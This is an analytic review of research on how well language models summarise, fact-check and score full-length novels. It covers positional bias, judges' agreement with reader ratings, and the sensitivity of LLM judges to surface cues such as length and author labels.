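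This is the best evidence that the imbalance Kim and colleagues noticed has persisted into 2026, and it comes from far more books. But it depends on automatic matching by GPT-OSS 120b, which had an F1 score of 80 against human labels for four of the novels. The researchers gave the model one chapter at a time so that its own trouble with long texts wouldn't distort the result. The standard is also imperfect, because a volunteer summarising a long novel may give the opening too much space, which would make a model that covered the book evenly seem to favour the end.

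Studies of other long documents report a different imbalance. *ARC* (2025) found that models' summaries of long legal cases drew mostly on the beginning and end, while human summaries of the same cases followed no fixed pattern. But in a second collection, the human summaries had the same bias as the models'. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) asked models to extract supporting evidence along with their summaries, and every model tested without further training neglected the middle. Training on documents with their sections shuffled could reduce the bias, but it made the citations worse. Neither result transfers directly to fiction, because the plot makes the last chapters important in a way that the last pages of a court judgment may not be.

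A model may produce a complete summary of a famous novel while making little use of the text in the prompt. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarise 25 classics, five times from the full text and five times from memory. The same two models then judged which summary was more complete in each of the 25 possible pairings of a book's full-text and memory summaries. Summaries from the full text won on average, but not for every book. For *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, Gemini's summaries from memory beat its summaries from the text in nearly every comparison. The same happened with *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest of the 25 books, for some combinations of summarising and judging models. Kim and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using new books. Hicke and colleagues used only old novels,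 so their models could also have drawn on memory.

### Asking about every part of the book

If a general summary leaves out chapter 15, the model could have failed to take in the chapter or rated it unimportant. HAMLET, the test presented in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, avoids this ambiguity with questions about each part of a novel in turn. It uses 16 novels, which average 101,000 tokens and were mostly published after January 2025.

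The researchers cut each novel into chunks of 4,000 tokens, about one chapter of Ruth's novel. GPT-4o extracted a tree of key facts from each chunk. The root is the chunk's main point, the branches are the developments that support it, and the leaves are specific details. For Ruth's chapter 20, the root might be that Ruth inherits the house, a branch that the solicitor reads the will aloud, and a leaf that a cousin receives the piano. GPT-4o then wrote questions that the chunk could answer, 814 in all, half about the plot and half about deeper meaning. Each tested model received the full novel and one question, and answered with a short summary. Recall is the share of the chunk's key facts that appear in the answer, so it measures coverage of one small part of the book.

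On the plot questions, six models from 2024 recalled 77% to 95% of the roots, 43% to 64% of the branches and 15% to 38% of the leaves. They scored somewhat lower on the questions about meaning. A person writing a short answer would also leave out details such as the piano, so the steep fall from roots to leaves is less alarming than it looks.

Comparing recall at different positions is more informative, because the same kinds of fact appear at different depths. Recall was lower for chunks between 20% and 80% of the way through a book, and for leaves the drop reached 10 percentage points. When the researchers divided the books into fifths, the gap between a model's best and worst fifth averaged 10.1 points on plot questions and 4.7 on questions about meaning. On plot questions it ranged from 4.2 points for GPT-4o mini to 12.8 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each fifth had only around 80 questions of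 each type, so some of the gap is chance. But the questions pointed to the relevant chunk, so an editorial preference for beginnings and endings can't fully explain why the models reported less about the middle.

HAMLET's faithfulness scores need more caution because it checks each sentence against the 4,000-token chunk alone. If a model adds a true fact from another chapter, the sentence counts as a hallucination. This could explain why, on average, only 57.7% of the sentences in answers about meaning and 55.0% of those in answers about plot counted as faithful, far below the rates that Kim and colleagues' readers found. In line with this explanation, faithfulness was lowest (27.4% on plot questions) for sentences that matched none of the chunk's key facts, which are the most likely to come from elsewhere in the book.

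The same study compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained to reason before answering. The reasoning version scored 12.8 points higher on faithfulness but 6.9 points lower on recall of key facts. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would have concluded that reasoning had improved the model's grasp of the novels.

### Whether mistakes depend on position

A model might also make more mistakes about the middle of a text than about its beginning or end. Wan, Vig and colleagues looked for this in summaries of news articles and scientific papers in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024). Most of their inputs were under 8,000 words, but the 100 documents in one collection averaged 88,000 words, close to the length of a novel.

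Wan and colleagues first had to keep coverage from distorting the faithfulness score. For example, a summary of five documents might have five sentences, each accurately reporting a different document. If one checks the whole summary against each document separately, four of the five sentences lack support every time, and the summary appears to be 20% faithful. They instead checked each sentence against the document that supports it best, so all five sentences in the example would pass.

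With this correction, summaries tended to be less faithful to documents in the middle than to the first and last ones. The pattern was clearest in scientific papers and news. In the 100-document collection, summaries by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were also less faithful to the middle documents, but those by Gemini 1.5 Pro were more faithful to them.

The middle sections of a scientific paper may be harder to summarise. To control for that, the researchers had GPT-4o summarise the same set of documents with the most important ones placed first, in the middle or last. The table gives the resulting faithfulness scores.

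| Material | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| News articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Research abstracts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100-document collection | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

These results support the U shape only weakly. The middle was the worst place for important material in two collections and the best place in two others. By far the largest effect was in the longest input, where faithfulness was about 22 points higher when the important documents came last than when they came first. That fits the emphasis on endings in book summaries better than it fits a neglected middle. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues added documents one at a time, faithfulness in several collections fell at first and then recovered as the models concentrated on the later documents.

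The simplest remedy tested, telling GPT-4o which documents to focus on, worked best. Telling it to focus on the first or last documents made it more faithful to them. Telling it to focus on the middle documents helped in two collections, but the model often failed to follow that instruction. For medical papers, telling it to focus on the first documents gave the best results for the middle ones.

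Wan and colleagues tried three more elaborate procedures: merging separate summaries of each document, updating a single summary after each document, and combining summaries made from every possible document order. All three produced less faithful summaries than one plain request. Updating gave especially lopsided results because the model tended either to keep its existing summary or to replace it with material from the newest document. One of Yang and Jin's chunk-based judges similarly revises a running review after every chapter, so it could have the same problem. But Wan and colleagues' inputs were short enough for a single request to work well. A single request is harder for the model with a whole novel, so merging might compare more favourably there.

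### Checking a summary against the book

Kim and colleagues paid about $40 per summary for human checking, so they also tested whether a model could do it. They chose seven of the shorter books and used the 723 claims that readers had marked as clearly faithful or clearly unfaithful, of which only 69 were unfaithful. The model received one claim at a time, with varying amounts of evidence, and had to label it true or false.

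| Checker | Evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five excerpts found by search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quotations chosen by the reader | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The entire book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The entire book | 0.58 |

The full text helped the checkers more than the passages that a human reader had picked out as evidence. Those passages were often too short to make sense alone, with "he" or "she" in place of a name. So the checkers got something from the rest of the book, but not enough to catch unfaithful claims reliably. Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly rejected 31 of the 654 faithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo caught 28 and wrongly rejected 48. Overall, Claude labelled 91.8% of the claims correctly, only slightly more than the 90.5% that a checker would have scored by calling every claim faithful.

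Most of the unfaithful claims that Claude accepted took several steps of reasoning to refute, and these are the claims a judge of plot most needs to catch. They made up three-quarters of the unfaithful claims it accepted, compared with half of all unfaithful claims. Claude 3 Opus had also accepted many false claims on NoCha, but readers had written those to be tricky. The false claims it accepted here were accidental errors by other models, so tricky test design doesn't fully explain the weakness.

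The order of the source text can affect a checker as well as a summariser. Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to check summaries that people had already marked for errors, and varied the position of the most relevant documents. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 61.7% with those documents in the middle and about 63% with them at either end. The average difference was small, but results for individual collections changed by up to 7.8 points. They changed most for news articles, even though these had no natural order. When GPT-4o checked each summary sentence against each document separately and accepted it if any document supported it, accuracy was almost the same as with the full text, and order no longer mattered. Wan and colleagues recommend this method.

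With novels, a checker gains far more from a short text, provided someone has already found the right passage. In HAMLET's validation, GPT-4o agreed with experts on 91.6% of sentences when it received only the relevant 4,000-token chunk. With an existing checking method that gave it the full novel, it agreed on 52.9%, hardly better than guessing. Some of that gap may come from the standard used to score the checker, since the full novel can support a sentence that the chunk doesn't. The comparison also favors the short text because HAMLET records which chunk each question came from, while a user checking an ordinary summary usually doesn't know where the evidence is.

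Summaries built in stages can partly avoid this problem because each stage leaves a record. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) checks a claim first against the intermediate summaries that produced it, then against the texts behind those summaries, and so on back to the book. At each stage, the model selects the numbered sentences that bear on the claim, so it can't invent a quotation. If one stage supports the claim but the stage before it doesn't, the error probably entered between them. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on summaries they rebuilt for 22 of the books that Kim and colleagues used, and it detected unsupported claims better than the alternatives they tried. In chunk-based judging, the same record could show whether a plot hole comes from the novel or from a summary, but it would not recover a scene that the first round of summaries left out.

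### Newer checkers

Kim and colleagues found that models can't reliably check a summary against a book, but evidence since 2024 has weakened that finding. *LongNovel* (2026) gave newer models passages of consecutive chapters, in English and Chinese, along with a summary that was either sound or contained errors. The model rated how consistent the summary was with the text, and a low rating counted as reporting an error. The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

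| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |

The older DeepSeek model got worse as the text grew longer and its successor did not, so longer text doesn't necessarily make a model worse. But the longest setting had only 100 summaries, so the plausible ranges are wide, at 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2.

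An 83% success rate on whole summaries is also better than it looks beside the 2024 results, which are for single claims, because a checker has many chances to raise a false alarm in a long summary. Suppose Claude 3 Opus had checked summaries of 24 claims each, the average in Kim and colleagues' study, with the error rates it had there. If its mistakes were independent, it would have passed fewer than a third of the error-free summaries. Its balanced accuracy would have been about 63% on an even mix of error-free summaries and summaries with two errors.

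Splitting the text did not reliably help the newer models. In one variant, a program matched short segments of the summary to parts of the novel, and the summary passed only if every segment did. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as with the full text, but DeepSeek-V3 fell to 50% at 100,000 tokens. *LongNovel* attributes the fall to the number of separate decisions, since one mistaken rejection fails a sound summary. Models that read the full text also often objected to a harmless paraphrase or a missing minor detail, and sometimes proposed a correction identical to the original sentence.

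Many of the errors in *LongNovel* are planted, and they may be easier to spot than natural ones. When the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on errors that models had made on their own, its accuracy at 16,000 tokens rose only from 56.8% to 57.7%. Adding planted errors to the training raised it to 77.3%, almost level with GPT-5.2. Planted errors may be useful training examples, but they may also leave traces in the wording that a model can learn to recognise without using the novel. Testing the trained model on the summaries without the novel would show how much of its accuracy depends on the book.

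## Whether overall scores agree with readers

A statement in a summary can be checked against the book, but a novel has no correct overall score, so researchers usually compare a judge's scores with ratings from people who have read the book. Yang and Jin ran the first large test of this kind on full-length novels. When a judge received the whole book in one prompt, its scores agreed with readers' ratings barely better than chance.

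### Six hundred new novels

Their collection, LongStoryEval, covers 600 novels published between 2024 and January 2025. It includes each book's average Goodreads rating, from one to five stars, and 340,000 reader reviews in total. The training data of every model in the test ended before 2024, so the models couldn't already know the books. The researchers set aside 150 novels for testing, chosen to cover a range of genres and ratings.

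Yang and Jin used language models to extract more than 1,000 aspects from the reviews, then grouped the most frequent ones under eight criteria for the judge. Five describe the book: plot and structure, characters, writing, world-building and themes. The other three describe the reader's experience: emotional impact, enjoyment, and whether the book lives up to its genre and premise. The judge received the title, genres and premise along with the text. It wrote a review and gave a score for each criterion, then did the same for the book overall. Goodreads users give a book a single star rating, so Yang and Jin had to compare all nine scores with the book's average rating.

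The researchers tried one-pass judging and their three chunk-based methods: averaged chapter scores, a running review, and a summary with excerpts. The commercial models' scores varied from run to run, so they averaged five runs.

### What the correlations mean

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which depends only on the order of the books. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of books and checks whether the judge and the readers put the same one higher. If C is the number of pairs on which they agree and D the number on which they disagree, then, ignoring ties,

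τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

and the judge has put a share of (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the right order. Identical rankings give a tau of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and opposite rankings give −1. The 150 test novels form 11,175 pairs, so a tau of 0.152 means that the judge got about 6,440 right and 4,740 wrong.

| Method | GPT-4o, tau | GPT-4o, pairs right | DeepSeek-v2.5, tau | DeepSeek-v2.5, pairs right |
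|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass (shorter books only) | 0.055 | 53% | 0.048 | 52% |
| Chapter scores averaged | 0.152 | 58% | 0.151 | 58% |
| Running review | 0.109 | 55% | 0.116 | 56% |
| Summary and excerpts | 0.134 | 57% | 0.144 | 57% |

Even in the best of these results, more than four in ten pairs are in the wrong order. Four other general-purpose models scored between 0.042 and 0.138 with the chunk-based methods.

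Yang and Jin observed that in the running review, a judge's favorable assessment of the early chapters tended to persist even when later chapters had problems. Unfavorable early assessments also persisted. The paper gives no figures for this effect, but it means a judge can process every chapter in turn and still base its score largely on the opening.

### Whether a one-pass judge failed to read

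The gap between 53% and 58% is only limited evidence that one-pass judges don't use the book. If a judge scored 150 books at random, its tau would fall between −0.11 and 0.11 about 95% of the time, and the range would be wider for fewer books. The one-pass results are well inside that range, so they are compatible with no agreement, but also with a true tau as high as 0.15. Both models show the gap, but they scored the same books, so the second result adds little independent confirmation. The differences among the three chunk-based methods are also too small to rank them with confidence.

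The methods were also tested on different sets of novels. Yang and Jin could run one-pass judging only on test novels that fitted into 128,000 tokens, while the chunk-based figures cover all 150. The longer novels may be easier to rank. If many of them were late volumes of popular fantasy series, for example, they would mostly attract fans and get high ratings. Running every method on the same shorter books would remove this problem.

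GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v2.5 also date from 2024. A poor result from an old model near the limit of its context window is weak evidence about a current model with most of its window unused.

The scores for the eight criteria weakly suggest shallow reading. GPT-4o's best one-pass results were for meeting expectations (tau = 0.084) and writing (0.079), compared with 0.033 for plot and −0.032 for enjoyment. DeepSeek's two best criteria were the same. A judge could assess the prose from a few pages, and the premise was in the prompt. But all these figures are within the range of chance, so the pattern may be an accident.

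### Generic reviews and unstable scores

The judges' written reviews are better evidence of whether they used the whole book than the correlations are. Yang and Jin report that one-pass judges often wrote generic criticism that missed what was particular to the story, even when prompted to summarise the book first. A judge that had used 120,000 tokens of a novel should have had many specific details to mention. Judges that wrote generic criticism could still have produced plausible scores by relying on surface cues.

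Reviews that cite specific details from a book can also be too favorable. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 stars. GPT-4o gave it 3.5, naming its setting, its characters and a twist involving altered memories, and calling the plot intricate. Yang and Jin found that many models focus on a book's strengths in this way and so give good scores to books that readers disliked. When asked for both strengths and weaknesses, the models became excessively critical instead. Adding the same half-star to every novel would not change how a judge ranks them, but if the judge finds something to praise in every book, its scores may no longer separate good books from bad ones.

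Yang and Jin suspect that long inputs cause the variation between runs, because the model may focus on different and sometimes irrelevant details each time. They note that the problem is smaller with short stories. Consistent with this, *SAGE* (2026) reports agreement above 94% between repeated evaluations of short stories by GPT-5-mini. However, that system puts each assessment through several rounds of checking, which may explain the high agreement as much as the length of the text does.

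Averaging five runs reduces random variation but can't remove an error that all five share. A judge that gave every novel a 7 would be consistent, but its scores wouldn't distinguish better novels from worse ones. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

Yang and Jin also tested how good a summary has to be. When GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model, wrote the summaries instead of GPT-4o, tau fell from 0.134 to 0.101 with GPT-4o as the judge and from 0.144 to 0.108 with DeepSeek. They describe this as no significant decline, and the drop amounts to fewer than two pairs in a hundred. More detailed summaries of each chapter raised tau slightly, to 0.149 with GPT-4o and 0.151 with DeepSeek. Detail may therefore help, but a judge evidently needs very little of it to reach this level of agreement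 with readers.

### How far readers agree with one another

Readers often disagree about how good a book is, which limits how closely a judge can agree with them. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, analysed 566,121 Goodreads ratings by 67,012 people of 49,674 books. Differences between books accounted for 3.5% of the variation in ratings, and differences in how generously readers generally rate accounted for 30.3%. The rest includes personal taste. The results were nearly the same for fiction alone. Among people who rated and reviewed often, the book's share rose to 7.7%, still less than half of the reader's share.

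These figures allow a rough comparison between the judges and individual readers. Suppose one Goodreads user rated all the books in a set. The user's general generosity wouldn't affect the ranking, and the book would explain about 5% of the remaining variation. If ratings followed a bell curve, the user's ranking would have a tau of about 0.14 with the ranking by average rating, which means it would put about 57% of pairs in the right order. A frequent reviewer, compared with the average of other frequent reviewers, would get about 60% right. GPT-4o got 58% right by averaging chapter scores.

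The comparison favors the judges, because Yang and Jin chose test books with a range of ratings, and books whose ratings are further apart are easier to put in order. Still, a person who had read every page could easily get a tau of 0.15, so a figure that low can't show that a judge failed to read the book.

When hundreds of people rate a book, averaging largely cancels out their differences. Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that one stranger's opinion of a book is almost worthless for predicting whether another reader will enjoy it, but by the same figures, the average of 500 independent ratings would be about 95% signal. LongStoryEval has more than 560 reviews per book, so its averages are probably stable, and a good enough judge could in principle predict them well.

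Those averages come from people who chose the book themselves, so a romance is rated mostly by readers of romance. Rosenbusch and Korthals also point out that Goodreads doesn't require anyone to have read a book before rating it. Some of the ratings therefore come from people who gave up after a few chapters or never started, and a judge could match those ratings without reading the whole book either.

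Annotators working under controlled conditions don't agree much better. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, asked volunteers to rate ten books written by language models. Their agreement was only 0.17 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also report that 70% of ratings were within one point of each other on a five-point scale, but two people choosing numbers at random would be that close 52% of the time. The volunteers read only five passages from each book, plus whatever the questions told them about the whole. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a similar collection in several languages, also used passages this way. Human ratings of a "whole book" can therefore also be based on samples.

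Readers trained in creative writing agree with each other much more than other readers do. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) had 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compare literary excerpts. Agreement on writing quality was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge whose scores correlate weakly with Goodreads ratings might therefore agree either more or less closely with editors.

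On short texts, a recent judge can match an individual annotator. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash rated 200 retold stories, and its ratings correlated on average at 0.44 with the median of three annotators. Each annotator's ratings correlated on average at 0.40 with the median of the other two. Other results on stories are worse. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human scores for stories written by people. The correlation (tau) was 0.31 for elaboration, which is close to counting details, but 0.01 for surprise. Since agreement can be this poor on stories, poor agreement on novels need not be due to their length.

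### High agreement without the full text

The best result on LongStoryEval came from NovelCritique, a judge that saw only a summary and excerpts of each novel. Yang and Jin built it by training a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 176,000 reviews of the 450 novels outside the test set. Before training, they adjusted each rating for how generous the reviewer usually was. They also corrected for people with moderate opinions being less likely to write a review. In their data, 17% of three-star ratings came with a review, compared with 22% of five-star ratings and 31% of one-star ratings.

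NovelCritique reached a tau of 0.277, or 64% of pairs in the right order. The same model without this training scored 0.124 on the same kind of input. The training contained nothing about the test novels, so the improvement must come mainly from learning what Goodreads readers like. Part of this may be as simple as learning which genres tend to get more stars. Comparing only books of the same genre would show how much of the improvement doesn't depend on genre. Either way, a judge trained on readers' preferences and given a summary can agree with readers better than one given every chapter.

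Yang, Wang and Jin (2026) report much higher agreement in a follow-up study, *ChangJuan*, again using summaries. They collected 300 recent Chinese novels, averaging 292,000 tokens, with ratings from the review site Douban, and tested judges on 90 of the newest. A model condensed each book into a summary of about 4,096 tokens and picked one excerpt each from the beginning, middle and end, so the judge received only a tiny part of the novel's wording.

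| Judge | Tau with Douban ratings | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.456 | 73% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.417 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 0.401 | 70% |
| CLEM (8B, trained on reviews) | 0.341 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.298 | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B (CLEM before training) | 0.248 | 62% |

GPT-4o appears in both studies, and its tau rose from 0.134 to 0.401, so better models can't explain the increase. The new summaries are more detailed, which may have helped, but more detail made little difference in the earlier study. The books and their ratings are the more likely cause. Douban converts users' one-to-five-star ratings to an average out of ten, and these novels' averages range from about 5 to 9. If these averages are more spread out than those on Goodreads, the novels are easier to rank. A judge's tau on one collection of books is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another.

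The follow-up also compared summaries with chapter-by-chapter scoring, in which the judge processes the entire text. Scores based on summaries agreed with readers at least as well. Using summaries can therefore reduce the cost of scoring, but the result makes agreement with readers even weaker evidence that a judge has used the whole book.

Agreement also depends on what readers are asked to rate. In *A Data-Oriented Model of Literary Language* (2017), readers in a large survey rated how literary a set of novels was, rather than how much they had enjoyed them. A statistical model based on patterns of words and grammar explained 76% of the variation in those ratings. The model used no information about plot, yet it predicted this rating of whole novels far better than any judge has predicted enjoyment. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu,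 Joshi and Dawson, 2026) recommends measuring particular qualities of a narrative instead of its general quality. The most helpful qualities for testing whether a judge uses the whole book would be ones that no excerpt reveals, such as whether the subplots are resolved.

### Expert judgments on shorter texts

Experts' answers to specific questions should provide a steadier standard than star ratings. Chen and colleagues assembled such judgments in LongJudgeBench, published in June 2026. Its 1,966 texts include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews and creative writing, and average 9,250 tokens. That is long for a test of judges but only about a thirteenth of a typical novel. The creative writing averages only 3,509 tokens, less than one chapter of Ruth's novel.

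For most of the collection, accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge and the experts put in the same order. The researchers tested each judge without help, with a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), with reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report, and with both the rubric and the reference material.

| Judge | No help | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
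| Qwen3-Max | 58.1% | 61.6% | 67.4% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.6% | 58.1% | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.9% | 61.5% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.9% | 61.3% | 61.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.6% | 55.9% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 49.8% | 51.1% | 54.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.1% | 53.2% | 47.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.9% | 43.0% | 47.4% | 55.5% |

The average over all 32 combinations is 56.4%. Some figures are below 50% partly because a judge gets no credit when it misses a tie, refuses to answer or runs out of room in its context window. The last two columns leave out creative writing, which has no reference material, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first two.

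References helped most when they came close to stating the answer. When judges had to decide whether the final answer to a problem was correct, references raised their average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%. Rubrics raised it from 54.8% to 70.8% on one set of research reports but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. On creative writing, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points, while the other seven judges stayed level or got slightly worse. A novel has no correct answer to use as a reference, and the creative writing results give little reason to expect that a better rubric would make a judge of fiction accurate.

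The effect of length depended on the kind of text. The researchers sorted the texts in each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges. Accuracy generally fell with length for surveys, answer checking and one set of research reports. It didn't fall for creative writing, and some judges did better on the longer pieces. This suggests that disagreement about taste, rather than length, limits agreement on fiction of a few thousand tokens, but the results don't show what happens at 120,000 tokens.

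Many of the judges were also sensitive to order. When the researchers swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the same position both times on 62% of pairs, while Kimi-K2.6 did so on only 10.6%. The scoring counts these contradictory pairs as half right, which implies that DeepSeek agreed with the experts on about 72% of the remaining pairs and Kimi on about 57%. DeepSeek's verdicts were more reliable when they stayed the same after the swap, but Kimi's greater consistency didn't make it more accurate than DeepSeek.

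### Current models and whole novels

Nobody appears to have repeated Yang and Jin's one-pass test on a large set of novels with 2026 models, although the books would now fit easily in their context windows. The closest recent study of complete works, *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), compared an automatic judge with human readers on 15 long stories written by models. The correlation was 0.55, and the judge scored the stories an average of 5.7 points higher than the readers did on a 100-point scale. Agreement was weakest on style and creativity, at 0.38, where the human readers also differed from one another by an average of 9 points. With only 15 stories, the true overall correlation could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.83.

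In an anecdote from *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"*, a novelist gave Gemini 3 all 450,000 words of their own fantasy novel, *Farisa's Crossing*, presented as a manuscript that a publisher was considering. The model scored it 87 out of 100. When the novelist reran the prompt with one added sentence saying that the publisher had rejected the author's other work 14 times, the score dropped to 35. According to the novelist, the model understood the book well both times and identified real weaknesses in it.

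If that account is right, the model could find and discuss what was in the novel, yet its score dropped by 52 points when a 13-word sentence was added to the prompt. A judge that understands a book but doesn't base its score on that understanding would produce this result. But the account covers only one book, relies on the book's author to assess how well the model understood it, and gives one score for each prompt. Yang and Jin's judges gave different scores in identical runs, so each prompt would need several runs to show how much of the drop the added sentence caused.

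## What moves a score: surface cues and altered texts

Adding a sentence about the author's past rejections cut the score of *Farisa's Crossing* by 52 points, though the novel itself was unchanged. Changing a surface cue while leaving the text alone is one way to test what a score depends on. The other is to keep the cues fixed and damage the text. If a judge uses the whole book, its score should barely change with a new blurb but change a lot when chapters are removed.

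### Cues that take little reading

Length is the best-documented cue, though most of the evidence comes from short texts. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, then asked four LLM judges to compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that the judges decided, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average gap fell to about one word and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can report more, but the study has no human verdicts to check this against.

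In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges marked short written answers and gave longer answers to the same question higher scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one model wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and their average scores were almost identical (0.875 and 0.868). The judges apparently rewarded answers for covering more of the marking criteria, which usually takes more words, rather than for length itself. A request to rate a plot has no such list of criteria, so length itself may affect the score more. *MMReview* (2025) found that models reviewing whole research papers tended to give longer papers higher scores, out of line with human reviewers.

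Polished prose is another cue that a judge can pick up from a page or two. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people and an LLM judge rated stories without being told who had written them. The people found little difference in quality between the human-written and model-written stories, but the judge gave every model-written story a perfect score on several measures, including originality and overall creativity. Fluent, familiar prose is a likely reason, but the models' plots may also have raised the scores.

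Information about the author can change a judge's verdict even when the text stays the same. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which passage better matched the intended style. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time. This fell to 29.8% when the passages had correct labels and rose to 64.1% when the researchers swapped the labels. Swapping the labels shifted the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. Labels that mentioned neither Queneau nor GPT-4 had about the same effect.

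Those labels concern whether the author is human or machine, not how famous the author is. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which LLM reviewers favoured research papers by well-known authors. A famous novelist's name could have a stronger effect because it may also lead the model to draw on reviews in its training data.

Genre and blurb could have a similar effect. Yang and Jin gave their judges each novel's title, genres and premise along with the text, so any of these could have influenced the scores. A simple check is to have the judge score a set of books from the title, author, genre and blurb alone. If the ranking is much the same as with the full text, the text has added little to it.

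A judge that agrees well with people may still be relying on surface cues, because people's verdicts follow them too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the LongJudgeBench team) used only the surface form of the texts to predict the verdicts in five public collections used to test judges. They correctly predicted between 55% and 67% of the verdicts, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers.

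### Subtracting the cues

Another cue is the usual course of a story. Tension tends to build and then ease at the end, so a model could guess much of a reader's reaction to a scene from its place in the story. *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such guesses work and then removed their effect.

In the study, 81 adults read short literary excerpts in Chinese, most of them translations, each divided into seven segments. After each segment, they rated how pleasant their feelings were (valence), how activated they felt (arousal) and how in control they felt (dominance), all on a scale from 1 to 9. Half of the 39 excerpts were under 750 characters, or about a page. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the same segments without seeing later ones.

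Readers' average arousal rose from 5.03 in the first segment to 5.71 in the sixth, then fell slightly to 5.64. The researchers predicted arousal in each excerpt from the average pattern in the other 38, without using the text. These predictions had a median correlation of 0.470 with readers' average ratings. A typical reader's correlation with the average of the other readers was only 0.274, so the predictions were more accurate than most individual readers' ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation was 0.607, only 0.137 higher than that of the predictions made without the text. For valence, the same method reached only 0.167, so position in the excerpt explains much less of the model's 0.725 correlation.

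To remove the shallow effects, Su and colleagues predicted readers' ratings of each excerpt from position and a dictionary of the emotional charge of Chinese words, after fitting the two together to the other 38 excerpts. They subtracted this prediction from the real ratings, and the remainder was the part of the response particular to that excerpt. For dominance, which the dictionary doesn't cover, they subtracted only the effect of position. They compared each model's ratings with the remainder for the correct excerpt and with the remainders for the 38 wrong ones.

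On all three scales, all three models' ratings correlated more strongly with the correct excerpt than with the median wrong excerpt, by 0.447 to 0.573. As a check, the researchers replaced the models' ratings with the same average curve for every excerpt, and the advantage disappeared.

This is good evidence against the view that only surface cues matter, but the match is far from exact. The correct excerpt came first out of 39 only 8% to 21% of the time, compared with 2.6% by chance. Each model also rated each excerpt only once. Finally, following a reader's feelings through a page of text is different from judging quality, and it doesn't require connecting distant chapters.

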